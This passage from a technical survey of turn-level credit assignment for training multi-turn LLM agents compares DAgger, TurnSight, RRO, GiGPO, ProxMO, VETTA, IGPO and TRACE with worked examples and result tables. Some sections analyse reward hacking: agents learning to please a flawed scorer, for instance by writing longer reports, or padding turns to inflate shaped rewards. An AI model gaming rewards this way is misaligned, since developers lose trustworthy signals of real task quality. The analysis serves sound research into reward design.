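Suppose an agent that learned only from recorded runs has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each turn and, having never practised recovery, fails at every turn after its first mistake. On average, it fails at about half a turn in a 10-turn task and about 15 turns in a 60-turn task. If it could recover immediately, it would fail at an average of only 0.6 turns in the longer task. In the worst case, the error from imitating recorded runs grows with the square of the task's length.

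Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger, is an older algorithm for this problem. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to language models. At each turn, either the agent or a stronger teacher model acts, chosen at random. The teacher acts often at first and less as training proceeds. Whichever one acts, the teacher records the action it would take in that state, and the agent trains to reproduce it. The agent therefore has a target in every state it reaches, including those its own mistakes led to. In theory, this makes the error grow linearly instead of quadratically.

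Li and colleagues used DAgger to train agents to fix software, with a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. On SWE-bench Verified, their 4-billion-parameter agent fixed 27.3% of the issues and their 8-billion-parameter agent fixed 29.8%. The best competing method reached 23.4% and 26.2% at the same sizes. In that method, the agent always acts alone and the teacher only scores its words, so early training consists largely of failed attempts. On 100 held-out tasks from the training collection, the smaller DAgger agent led by only one task.

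DAgger needs a teacher that is available at every turn and can act well in whatever situation the agent has reached, including after the agent's own mistakes. Such a teacher is easy to find for a small model, but not for the strongest model. DAgger also still ties the agent to a single path, since it trains the agent to reproduce the one action the teacher wrote at each turn, even when many others would have worked.

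### TurnSight: learn from what happened next

The results of an agent's later tool calls contain information it lacked when it acted. *TurnSight* (2026), by several of the people behind MatchTIR, uses these results in place of a reference trajectory. As in Liu and colleagues' method, a teacher re-evaluates what the agent wrote using extra information, in this case the later tool results. If these results lead the teacher to assign an action a lower probability, the action was probably a poor one.

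It isn't obvious how far ahead the teacher should look. *TurnSight* builds several views that reach different distances into the future and selects signals that have the same direction across views. For example, the Milan search might look bad as soon as its results arrive, and still look bad once the Rome search and the booking are visible. The method then compares the signal with those from other attempts at the same task, and uses it to enlarge or shrink the turn's GRPO advantage.

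The benefit of looking further ahead has some independent support. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models scored 2,849 actions from 167 trajectories, each time seeing progressively more of the later trajectory. In one household example, a judge that saw only the immediate result missed that heating a mug had depended on earlier steps, and the full trajectory helped it recognize this. However, the experiment mainly measured how much the ranking of actions changed, which does not establish that the ranking improved.

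Liu and colleagues' paper includes a comparison for a 4-billion-parameter model. They took the first three results from the *TurnSight* paper and produced the last two themselves:

| Method | Use of the recorded run | FTRL | Average over three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 28.49 | 25.26 |
| MatchTIR | Target for rewards | 33.51 | 34.76 |
| TurnSight | None in the teaching signal | 38.44 | 37.51 |
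| Self-distillation on all turns | Context for the teacher | 43.56 | 39.92 |
| Self-distillation on matched turns | Context for the teacher | 43.99 | 41.39 |

TurnSight beat MatchTIR without using a record for its turn-level signal, which is the most encouraging result here for open-ended work. Having a record still helped, but the last two rows come from a different group's training runs, and the size of the gap is uncertain.

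TurnSight changes the size of an advantage but never its sign, which still depends on the score for the final result. In the failed congestion attempt, the agent found the right study and then misread it, and the search received an advantage of −1. TurnSight could shrink that to −0.2, for example, but could not make it positive.

Several related methods depend more directly on the result of an attempt. *ToolOPD* (2026) gives a teacher each attempt and whether it succeeded or failed, and the teacher writes a general lesson from it. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) includes the correct answer in the prompt used to find the mistake in a failed attempt. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) uses a model to diagnose each turn and suggest a better action, and gives the teacher this advice along with the attempt's final reward. *DART-SD* (2026) finds where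 a failed attempt went wrong and searches successful attempts for a way to recover, so it requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded.

An exception is the teacher in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), which is given only the task, the history and the action's observed consequence. It can also shift probability towards words the agent didn't choose, so its effect doesn't depend on whether a final score is positive or negative.

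### When nobody can check the report

Suppose a developer applies these methods to the congestion report, which has no expected answer and no agreed way to score the result. TIER can't award the 5 points for the answer. It can still award the other 5, but almost any search query is well formed and runs without error, so nearly every attempt will earn them all and the advantages will be zero. TurnSight has the same difficulty because it has no advantages to enlarge or shrink. PACT would need a recorded research run that someone had verified.

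DAgger would still work, because its training loss doesn't include a score for the result. The agent would learn to research the way its teacher does, including the teacher's bad habits. A teacher that sees the consequences of each action could also still be used, and it would catch some errors. For example, it would see that a search returned nothing about air quality. But if the search returns a persuasive study with a flawed method, a teacher that is only a copy of the agent will probably be persuaded too.

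The methods therefore solve only some of the problems with recorded runs. An agent no longer has to follow one path if the developer can check its final result, as in TIER. It can get guidance in states that no recorded run covers, either from a better model or from its own later results. Developers also don't have to produce the recorded runs, although TIER requires an expected answer instead. None of the methods establishes which query was right for a report whose quality nobody can measure. Later tool results show what a query found, but whether that was worth finding depends on what makes the report good.

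## Is a score for the final result enough?

If the developer can score the finished congestion report, a recorded run is unnecessary, because several methods can divide the final score among the turns that led to it. These methods work well in simulated households and shops, where a program checks the result, agents keep returning to the same situations, and starting again is easy. Research reports are harder to check, and agents writing them return to the same situations less often and can't start again as easily. There is a theoretical argument that final scores alone can be enough, and experiments comparing them with finer rewards give mixed results.

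### Sampling continuations

The most direct way to measure what a turn contributed is to let the agent finish the task several times from that point and average the final scores. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RRO*, use this average as the reward for turn $t$:

$$r(s_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R\left(\tau_{1:t} \oplus \hat{\tau}^{(j)}\right)$$

Here $\tau_{1:t}$ is the attempt through turn $t$, $\hat{\tau}^{(j)}$ is one of $m$ sampled continuations, $\oplus$ joins the two, and $R$ is the final score. If that score is always 0 or 1, the average estimates the agent's chance of success from this point.

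Suppose the agent has just opened the newspaper article, and one of four continuations from there ends in an acceptable report, so that turn scores 0.25. For its next turn, the agent first proposes a search on the history of congestion charging. All four continuations fail, so the search scores 0. The agent then proposes the search for roadside pollution measurements, which scores 0.75 because three of four continuations succeed. RRO stops trying candidates once one scores at least as high as the previous turn, so it stops here and trains the model to prefer the roadside search to the history search. If the first candidate had scored at least 0.25, the published algorithm would have had no other candidate to compare it with.

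Wang and colleagues show that a qualifying candidate always exists, because the true value of the previous turn is an average over the agent's possible next actions, and at least one of them must be at or above that average. But the estimates are noisy. With four continuations, an action that leaves the true chance of success at 25% will score 0.5 or more about a quarter of the time.

The experiments used Gemma-2, a model with 2 billion parameters, on WebShop and on InterCode-SQL, a benchmark of database queries. Both give a final score between 0 and 1, shown here out of 100:

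| Method | WebShop | Samples | InterCode-SQL | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying expert trajectories | 48.94 | 0 | 45.33 | 0 |
| ETO, which learns from the outcomes of whole attempts | 52.34 | 1 | 47.13 | 1 |
| Turn scores, fixed number of candidates | 61.20 | 5 | 54.68 | 5 |
| RRO | 62.91 | 1.86 | 55.08 | 1.64 |

Turn scores derived from outcomes added roughly ten points to ETO's result on WebShop, but took more computation. RRO's contribution is mainly that it needs fewer samples. Every trained model in the table was first trained to copy expert trajectories, and this step produced the largest gain on WebShop, from 12.62 to 48.94. The method can therefore score turns without a recorded run, but these experiments still relied on recorded runs for the initial training.

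The sample counts appear to cover only candidate actions, and each candidate also needs $m$ continuations. For a 60-turn attempt with one candidate per turn and four continuations per candidate, the agent would take about 7,000 extra turns. If each continuation ends in a research report, a grader also has to score 240 reports.

Continuation sampling also requires a way to return to turn $t$. A developer can easily reset a simulated household, but an agent can't unsend an email to an expert. Research is fairly convenient because most searches and page visits change nothing in the world, and the developer can resume an attempt by giving the model its transcript again. Zhang cautions that this doesn't restore everything. For example, the search engine may now return different pages. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical continuations to measure how much the scores vary on their own.

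### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

GRPO already runs several attempts at each task. If two of them reach the same web page and then do different things, their results provide some information about which action was better, at no extra cost. Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) uses this information by adding a second advantage to GRPO's. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, write the sum as

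$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{E} + \omega A_{i,t}^{S},$$

where $A_i^{E}$ is the advantage of the whole attempt, $A_{i,t}^{S}$ compares the action at turn $t$ with others taken from the same state, and $\omega$ is a weight, set to 1 in their experiments. The comparison uses the rewards from turn $t$ onward, multiplied by 0.95 for each turn of delay.

In the first congestion example, attempts 1 and 4 both succeeded, so GRPO rewarded attempt 4's three repeated searches as much as everything else. Grouping by state separates the actions on the results page:

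| Action on the results page | Discounted result | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 opens the study | 0.95 | +0.06 |
| Attempt 4 repeats the search | 0.81 | −0.08 |
| Attempt 4 repeats it again | 0.86 | −0.04 |
| Attempt 4 repeats it a third time | 0.90 | +0.01 |
| Attempt 4 opens the study | 0.95 | +0.06 |

(GiGPO also rescales these differences, which doesn't change their signs.) The first two repeats now count against the agent, which plain GRPO could not do. But attempt 2 opened the same study and later misread it, so its result is 0. If attempt 2 joins the group, the average falls to 0.75, its correct decision to open the study gets −0.75, and all three repeats become positive. Each action still has only one result, which is affected by whatever happened later. Continuation sampling reduces this noise by averaging several results for the same action, while GiGPO needs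 many attempts to pass through the same state.

Even in simple environments, many states occur only once. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, found that 30% to 36% of steps in ALFWorld had no match, and therefore received no step-level advantage. Their method, ProxMO, replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. It compares the words in two states, giving rare words more weight, and obtains a similarity between 0 and 1. The baseline for attempt $i$ at turn $t$ is then a weighted average of the group's discounted results:

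$$B_i = \sum_j w_{ij} R_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\text{sim}(i,j)/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{\text{sim}(i,k)/0.1}}, \qquad A_i^{S} = R_i - B_i$$

This only partly solves the problem of unmatched states, because an unusual state still produces almost no signal. The sum includes the attempt itself, which has a similarity of 1. Suppose an attempt fails while the seven others in its group succeed. If the other attempts' states have a similarity of 0.9 to the failed attempt's state, the baseline is 0.72 and the failed attempt gets an advantage of −0.72. At a similarity of 0.5, about 95% of the weight falls on the failed attempt itself, and its advantage shrinks to −0.05.

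A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with ProxMO succeeded on 90.6% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 85.2% for GiGPO, and training took only about 1% longer than with GRPO. ProxMO also adjusts the whole attempt's advantage for task difficulty, but this adjustment never exceeds 2.4% at the published settings, so the state comparison probably accounts for most of the gain.

Matching is much harder for research reports, as it was with recorded runs, and similar wording doesn't reliably mean similar content. A study that found an effect on air quality and one that found none could use nearly the same words.

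Matching by web page also ignores what the agent already knows. An agent that has read the monitoring study is likely to start writing when it returns to the results page and to produce a good report. One that hasn't read it may search again and do worse. A comparison based on the page alone would credit the decision to start writing, although the earlier reading made the difference. Zhang proves more generally that if something missing from the log influences both the action and the result, the log can be consistent with the action having either helped or harmed. Matching on the full history avoids this problem when the history contains everything the agent acted on, but then hardly any states match.

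### Learning to predict the final score

Instead of running more attempts, a developer can train a critic, the second model that PPO uses, to predict the final score from an unfinished attempt. A turn then earns credit if it raises the prediction. With $V(s_k)$ as the critic's prediction before turn $k$, the change at that turn is

$$\delta_k = r_k + \gamma V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k),$$

and a standard procedure combines this change with later ones:

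$$A_k = \delta_k + \gamma\lambda A_{k+1}.$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls how much the advantage depends on the critic's next prediction versus what happened afterwards. Here are invented predictions for attempt 2. The last column uses $\gamma = \lambda = 0.95$, the turn-level settings in *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

| Turn | Prediction before | Prediction or result after | Advantage with $\lambda = 0$ | Advantage with $\lambda = 0.95$ |
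|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the study | 0.25 | 0.70 | +0.42 | −0.18 |
| Reads it | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.06 | −0.66 |
| Writes the opposite conclusion | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the search receives the correct credit if the critic is accurate. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the search receives part of the penalty for the report, though much less than under GRPO. The higher setting reduces the effect of an inaccurate critic on the agent, but it needs more attempts for these misplaced penalties to average out.

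VETTA has two sets of predictions, one made before each turn and one before each token. It uses the turn's advantage as the average for the whole turn and adjusts individual tokens around that average:

$$A_{k,j} = A_k^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\left(A_{k,j}^{\text{token}} - \bar{A}_k^{\text{token}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{A}_k^{\text{token}}$ is the average token advantage in turn $k$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. In Chen and colleagues' WebShop test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, simply adding the two advantages gave a success rate of 55.0%, and subtracting the average first raised it to 72.8%. A critic trained and used only at the turn level reached 68.0%, so most of that performance did not require token-level credit.

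Full-sized critics take a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues used only the first two of the model's 28 layers for theirs. On ALFWorld, this cut the critic's median time per training step from 152 seconds to about 20, and the small critic also led to higher success rates than the full one.

Several of these papers use the same two Qwen2.5 base models, which allows a rough comparison of success rates. The GRPO and GiGPO figures come from the original GiGPO paper.

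| Method | How it assigns credit | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Same for every turn | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | Matching states | 86.1% | 67.4% | 90.2% | 75.2% |
| ProxMO | Similar states | 90.6% | 67.1% | 94.5% | 76.5% |
| VETTA | Critic | 91.9% | 73.8% | 95.5% | 76.0% |

All three alternatives beat GRPO by a wide margin using only the final result. The ranking among them is much less certain. When Fang and colleagues ran GiGPO on WebShop with the smaller model, they got 62.3%, five points below the original figure. That gap is larger than most of the differences between the last three rows. Chen and colleagues' error bars come from testing one trained model repeatedly, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

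A critic doesn't need a resettable environment or repeated states, which makes it the most natural of these methods for research. But it needs many scored attempts to learn from, and Zhang notes that accurate prediction is notoriously difficult over long texts. ALFWorld has only six types of household task, while each research question involves new sources and new ways to fail. The critic is needed only during training, so the developer can make prediction easier by showing it information that the agent doesn't have. SWEET-RL, another method for multi-turn agents, does this. But if that information is a correct solution, it may not exist for an open-ended task.

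### Working backwards from success

Hindsight credit assignment, a method from classical reinforcement learning, asks how much more common an action is among successful attempts than among all attempts. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)} = \frac{P(a\mid s,\text{success})}{P(a\mid s)}.$$

Suppose that after reading the newspaper article, the agent searches for roadside measurements 20% of the time, but that search is the next action in 60% of the attempts that succeed from that point. The ratio is 3, so the search triples the chance of success. If the chance was 25% before the search, it is 75% after it, and the advantage of the search is +0.5. Continuation sampling would give the same figure with enough samples.

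The agent's model supplies $P(a\mid s)$ directly, but $P(a\mid s,\text{success})$ is hard to estimate. Estimating it by counting requires many successes from the same state, which brings back the problem of matching states. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan et al., 2026) introduces HCAPO, which uses a language model to make the estimate. According to Zhang, HCAPO adds this kind of retrospective analysis to GRPO. This avoids running more continuations, but a language model's estimate of which actions mattered is weaker evidence than a measured difference in results. Zhang argues that developers should check such estimates against real continuations before treating them as causal.

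### When the final score is wrong

All of these methods assume the final score is correct. If the scorer gives higher scores to longer reports, continuation sampling will accurately measure how much each search adds to the expected length, and a critic will learn to predict length. Better credit assignment would help the agent learn faster what the scorer rewards, whether or not the developer wanted it.

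Random errors are less dangerous, but averaging them out takes many continuations. Suppose repeated continuations from one turn produce scores with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a good search raises the report's score by 0.05. With 16 continuations for each of two searches, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores is still 0.07, which is larger than the improvement.

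There is also no credit to divide among turns when every attempt gets the same score. If an agent succeeds in 4% of attempts and the developer runs them in groups of eight, about 72% of groups contain no success. Continuations of those attempts might all fail too. This is less of a problem for open-ended tasks with graded scores, because two bad reports are rarely equally bad.

### A theoretical case for outcome rewards

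Many researchers have assumed that learning from final scores is fundamentally harder than learning from scores for each step. The apparent obstacle is the number of possible trajectories. Even two choices at each of 60 turns produce about $10^{18}$ trajectories, and no dataset could include more than a tiny fraction of them.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie argue in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) that this obstacle is smaller than it looks. Their main theorem is that, under standard assumptions about coverage, the amount of data needed with outcome supervision exceeds the amount needed with process supervision by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. The number of trajectories grows exponentially.

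Coverage describes how well the training data include the situations and actions that a good policy would produce. In reinforcement-learning theory, a common way to measure it is

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

where $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often the good policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is how often this happens in the data. If $C$ is 10, everything the good policy does appears in the data at least a tenth as often. If the good policy depends on a search that no attempt in the data ever ran, $C$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

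This assumption is reasonable in a small maze, where many routes pass through the same squares. It is much harder to meet for a language-model agent whose state is the entire conversation so far. Such states rarely recur, so covering every state that a good agent might reach means covering almost every good trajectory. The theorem would still hold, but both of the learning methods it compares would need an impractical amount of data. Coverage can improve if the agent summarises its work so that different histories become equivalent, such as "has measured pollution data, still needs to account for cleaner engines", but this brings back the problem of deciding which histories count as equivalent.

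A polynomial factor can also matter in practice. If it were the square of the number of turns, a 60-turn task could need 3,600 times as much data, which is far less than $10^{18}$ times but still more than any developer would accept. The theorem is also about how much information the data contain, so it doesn't guarantee that GRPO or any other particular algorithm will extract it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie suggest that any gap in experiments probably comes from the limitations of algorithms, but those limitations still affect a developer with a limited budget. Finally, the theorem takes the outcome score as given, so it doesn't show that the score is a good measure of a research report.

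Their second result connects the two kinds of supervision. When the developer has a verifier or can sample continuations, the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward model, so good step scores don't have to come from human judges. RRO's rule is close to this idea because, when there is no reward until the end, checking whether a turn scores at least as high as the previous one amounts to checking whether its estimated advantage is at least zero.

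### Direct comparisons

Wang and Ammanabrolu tested different reward frequencies in TextWorld, a text adventure game that can award points for progress as well as for finishing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 3,000 episodes using either PPO, which has a critic, or RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others. Before training, the model succeeded 29% of the time.

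| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (only for finishing) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

With both algorithms, the most frequent rewards worked better than a reward only for finishing, but PPO learned nothing measurable from rewards of intermediate frequency. Chen and colleagues found equally mixed results in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Adding intermediate rewards raised GRPO's success rate from 28.7% to 60.9%, but lowered GiGPO's from 63.8% to 47.7% and VETTA's from 84.9% to 80.7%. So an algorithm that already divides the final score well among turns may gain nothing from extra rewards, even when the game itself supplies them.

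The choice of algorithm also matters when the reward comes only at the end. On a simple set of TextWorld tasks, Wang and Ammanabrolu's 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 88% with PPO, 51% with RLOO and 18% with GRPO, compared with 15% before training. PPO's critic may explain part of its lead, but much of the variation must come from something other than how credit is divided, because RLOO and GRPO both give a whole attempt a single advantage and still differ by 33 points.

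Zhu and colleagues studied how outcome-only training affects individual turns. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO and compared its next action with that of the untrained model in the same states. They measured action quality on FrozenLake, a small grid game where a program can calculate the value of every move, and on a programming task where unit tests could grade the code submitted at each turn. The trained model completed more tasks, but its average action was no better. It chose the better action in 42.8% of FrozenLake states and 46.8% of programming states.

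The training had mainly improved the agent's ability to recover from errors. After a deliberately introduced error, the trained model chose the better action about two-thirds of the time in both tasks. It then solved 51.3% of these FrozenLake games, compared with 38.6% for the untrained model. On the programming task, the trained model solved 38.5% and the untrained model 22.9%.

Whether this is a problem depends on the task. A programmer who can run the tests loses little by submitting a rough first version, and the agent may have learned to do the same. For a research agent, a poor first search usually does little harm either. But recovering from a poor start uses up turns, and when Zhu and colleagues allowed only a quarter of the usual number, GRPO's advantage over the untrained model disappeared. On the programming task, GRPO scored 29.2%, below the untrained model's 34.0%. An agent also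 can't recover from an action that is irreversible.

They then tested whether finer credit would fix this. In FrozenLake it largely did. Exact values for each move and GiGPO both made the agent more reliable with few turns. On BFCL, the tool-call benchmark, no exact values exist, and GiGPO and PPO did about as well as GRPO when turns were scarce. Using GPT-5.6 Sol to judge each action didn't help consistently either.

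A simpler change worked better. Zhu and colleagues kept the outcome reward but varied the maximum number of turns from one task to the next during training, and told the agent how many it had left. They call this BudgetMix. These are averages over four benchmarks and four turn limits, where a task counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
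| None | 34.8% | 39.9% |
| GRPO | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| GiGPO | 40.9% | 42.0% |
| PPO | 40.3% | 46.4% |
| GRPO with BudgetMix | 44.3% | 50.6% |

GiGPO's large gains on ALFWorld and WebShop don't appear here, and with the larger model it did worse than GRPO. BudgetMix has an advantage in this comparison because the test also varied the number of turns. At the full turn limit, its lead over GRPO was usually one or two points. Still, BudgetMix made agents more efficient without scoring individual turns, and a developer could use it for research reports if the final score is sound.

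In Wang and Ammanabrolu's software experiment, performance depended heavily on how the final result was scored. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO and changed only the reward. Performance was 4% before training. It reached 4.2% with a reward for passing every test, and 22% with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. They describe the second reward as dense, but it appears to be a finer score for the finished code, not a judgement of each turn. The evaluation had only 25 tasks, and it favoured the second reward because it also measured the share of tests passed.

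When model-written tests replaced the real ones, performance reached 7.2% with CodeRM-8B, a model built to write tests, and 9.3% with GPT-4.1. Even GPT-4.1's tests recovered less than a third of the gain from the real tests.

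## What can be done when the right answer is known but the path is not?

When the developer knows the answer to a question, a program can score each turn by checking whether it brought the agent closer to that answer. This requires a reference answer but no reference trajectory, so the agent may follow any route. The congestion report has no reference answer, so suppose for now that the user asks only how much roadside nitrogen dioxide fell in the first year of a city's congestion charge, and that the developer knows the answer is 11%.

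### Looking for the answer in the search results

The simplest check is to search the text a tool returns for the known answer. In their two-turn experiment with trivia questions, Wei and colleagues gave the search turn 0.2 if the tool ran properly and another 0.5 if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in the results. The answer turn earned 1 for an exact match, plus smaller amounts for containing the answer and for correct format.

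Rewarding the two turns separately produced many more exact matches than using a single total reward, but it improved the searches much less. The search results contained the answer about 74% of the time with the single total and 79% with separate rewards, so most of the gain came from what the agent did after searching.

Text search produces both false positives and false negatives. It finds an answer such as "2" on almost any page, but misses the right answer when a page says pollution "fell by about a ninth". A search that finds the right study but not the number gets no reward. *StepSearch* (2025) gives finer feedback by comparing each query with reference keywords, but it needs those keywords for every subtask, so it still requires part of a reference trajectory.

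For their longer searches, Wei and colleagues used a language model as the judge and included the correct answer in its prompt. A turn earned 0.3 for information that helped towards that answer and lost 0.1 for every search so far. This worked when they trained on whole attempts, with exact matches averaging 44.7%. When they split the attempts into single turns and trained on each one separately, the average was only 29.3%, although the agents often earned high turn rewards.

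The same group also tried turn rewards in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where the goal is known but the moves are not. Agents trained with PPO solved 38% of puzzles with a reward for success only, 51% with all rewards added into one total, and 66% with separate rewards for each turn. But each puzzle had a single box, so the reward for putting a box on its target arrived only when the puzzle was solved. Before that, agents received only a format reward and a small penalty for each step, neither of which identifies a good move.

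### IGPO: how probable is the answer now?

A language model assigns a probability to any text it is given, including text it didn't write. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, use this to measure progress. Their method, IGPO, takes the transcript after each turn, appends the correct answer as if the agent had just given it, and computes the answer's average log-probability under the agent's own model:

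$$\ell_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log \pi(a_j \mid q, o_{\le t}, a_{<j}), \qquad r_t = \ell_t - \ell_{t-1}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o_{\le t}$ is everything up to turn $t$, and $a_1,\dots,a_L$ are the tokens of the answer. The reward $r_t$ is positive if the turn made the answer more probable. An average log-probability of −4 corresponds to a probability of about 2% per token, −2 to 14%, and −1 to 37%.

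Unlike continuation sampling, IGPO doesn't require the agent to generate any extra text. It scores all the turns of an attempt in a single pass through the model, which added less than 0.02% to the time of a training step. It also provides a signal when every attempt at a question fails, because some failed attempts come closer to the answer than others.

IGPO normalises these gains across the group, normalises the final scores separately, and gives each turn the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Wang and colleagues trained agents to answer questions with Google Search and measured word overlap with the correct answers. These are averages over seven datasets for two sizes of Qwen2.5:

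| Reward | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Gains in answer probability only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

Rewarding the gains alone worked slightly better than rewarding the final answer alone, and combining the two worked much better than either, especially with the smaller model. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller model's larger improvement to how often all the scores in a group were identical, which gives GRPO no training signal. The middle row suggests that the agents didn't game the reward badly in this setting, though Wang and colleagues take it as evidence for the stronger claim that agents can't game it.

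*IG-Search* (2026), which also scores searches by information gain, found a smaller benefit. It reports an average of 43.0% exact matches with a 3-billion-parameter model, 0.9 points above GiGPO, the method that compares actions taken from the same state, and 1.6 points above the best method that scores whole attempts. *CIGPO* (2026) applies information gain to choosing passages from local documents, and *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it to decide which unfinished attempts to extend.

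### TRACE: a fixed scorer and relative progress

Because IGPO scores turns with the model it is training, the same turn can earn a different reward later in training. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use the frozen starting model instead. They also measure progress differently. If $\ell_k$ is the answer's average log-probability after $k$ turns, the remaining gap is $d_k = -\ell_k + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small offset that prevents division by zero. The value of $S_k$, the transcript after $k$ turns, is

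$$V(S_k) = \log\frac{d_0}{d_k}.$$

The next turn earns credit $\delta_k = \log(d_k/d_{k+1})$, the amount by which it raises this value. This credit has the same form as credit from a critic, the model that predicts final scores, but it doesn't require training one.

Suppose the agent reads a newspaper article, finds the monitoring study and then reads it. The average log-probability of "11%" starts at −4 and is −4, −2 and −1 after the three turns. Ignoring the offset, the credits are:

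| Turn | Log-probability before | After | Raw gain | TRACE credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the newspaper article | −4 | −4 | 0 | log(4/4) = 0 |
| Finds the study | −4 | −2 | 2 | log(4/2) = 0.69 |
| Reads the study | −2 | −1 | 1 | log(2/1) = 0.69 |

IGPO's reward before normalisation is the raw gain, which is twice as large for the second turn as for the third. TRACE gives both turns the same credit because each halved the remaining gap. In an example from the paper, two turns each raised the log-probability by about 3.55, one from −5.12 to −1.57 and the other from −10.66 to −7.11. TRACE gave 1.18 to the turn that ended at −1.57 and only 0.41 to the other, which still left the agent far from the answer.

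### What happens to padding

The three credits in the table sum to 1.39, which is log 4. They had to, because each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\left[V(S_{k+1}) - V(S_k)\right] = V(S_T) - V(S_0) = \log\frac{d_0}{d_T}$$

The sum telescopes, so the total depends only on the first and last states. A repeated search that leaves the log-probability at −1 earns log(1/1) = 0. If the agent reads something confusing that lowers the log-probability to −2, it loses 0.69, then gains 0.69 when the log-probability returns to −1.

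A similar-looking formula, which sets the credit to the raw gain divided by the gap before the turn, lacks this property. An agent that went from −4 to −1 in one turn would earn 3/4 = 0.75, while one that stopped at −2 on the way would earn 2/4 + 1/2 = 1. The agent could then raise its total by spreading the same progress over more turns.

IGPO's raw gains telescope too, but its normalisation subtracts the group's average gain from every turn. If the average is positive, a turn that changes nothing gets a negative reward, which is helpful. On a hard question where most searches turn up distracting material, the average can be negative, in which case a turn that changes nothing gets a positive reward.

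TRACE doesn't normalise its turn credits, but the version that Tao and colleagues trained gives up exact telescoping for another reason. A search may return only a list of links, and the answer becomes more probable when the agent opens one of them. One-step credit would reward only the opening. TRACE therefore gives each turn a weighted average of its own credit and those of the next few turns:

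$$c_k^{(K)} = \frac{\sum_{u=k}^{h} \gamma^{u-k}\delta_u}{\sum_{u=k}^{h}\gamma^{u-k}}, \qquad h = \min(k+K-1,\; T-1)$$

With the published settings of $K = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, the credits in the example become 0.41, 0.69 and 0.69, for a total of 1.80. The newspaper article gets 0.41 because it comes just before two useful turns. If the agent runs a useless search before reading the article, that search gets 0.18 and the total rises to 1.98. If the useless turn comes at the end instead, the total falls to 1.31. Padding can therefore increase the total again if it comes shortly before progress.

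TRACE adds each turn's credit to the GRPO advantage with a listed weight of 0.2, and turns near the end of an attempt also get an extra share of the GRPO advantage. Suppose the agent in the example then writes the wrong number, and GRPO gives the attempt −1. The three turns get about −1.12, −1.12 and −1.18, so the search that found the study is still penalized. If every attempt in the group has the same score, GRPO contributes nothing, and the turns get +0.08, +0.14 and +0.14. At this weight, the turn credits matter most when GRPO has no signal. But in the paper's own test of weights from 1 upwards, 3 worked best, which is hard to reconcile with the listed 0.2.

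### Does the extra reward change the goal?

Any added reward might lead the agent to pursue the reward instead of the task. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one kind of added reward is safe in this respect. The developer chooses any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. This is potential-based reward shaping, and it leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof relies on telescoping. Over a whole attempt, the discounted additions sum to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. All attempts at a task start from the same state, and if the potential of every finished attempt is set to zero, they all receive the same total, $-\Phi(s_0)$. Adding the same amount to every attempt can't change which is best.

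TRACE's one-step credit has this form, with $\Phi = V$ and $\gamma = 1$, but it doesn't meet the condition on the end of the attempt. In the example, the additions total log 4, while an attempt that found nothing would get 0. To satisfy the theorem, TRACE would have to subtract log 4 when the agent gave its answer. Because it doesn't, it gives more reward to attempts whose transcripts make the answer more predictable, even among attempts that answer correctly. This changes the goal, though the change could be useful because an agent that found the number gets more reward than one that guessed it.

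The theorem also assumes that training maximises the total reward from each turn onwards. TRACE credits a turn only with progress made within its three-turn window, so it can undervalue a search whose benefit appears ten turns later. Tao and colleagues cite the theorem as a related idea and don't claim that it applies to their method. They rely on the outcome reward to keep the agent aimed at correct answers.

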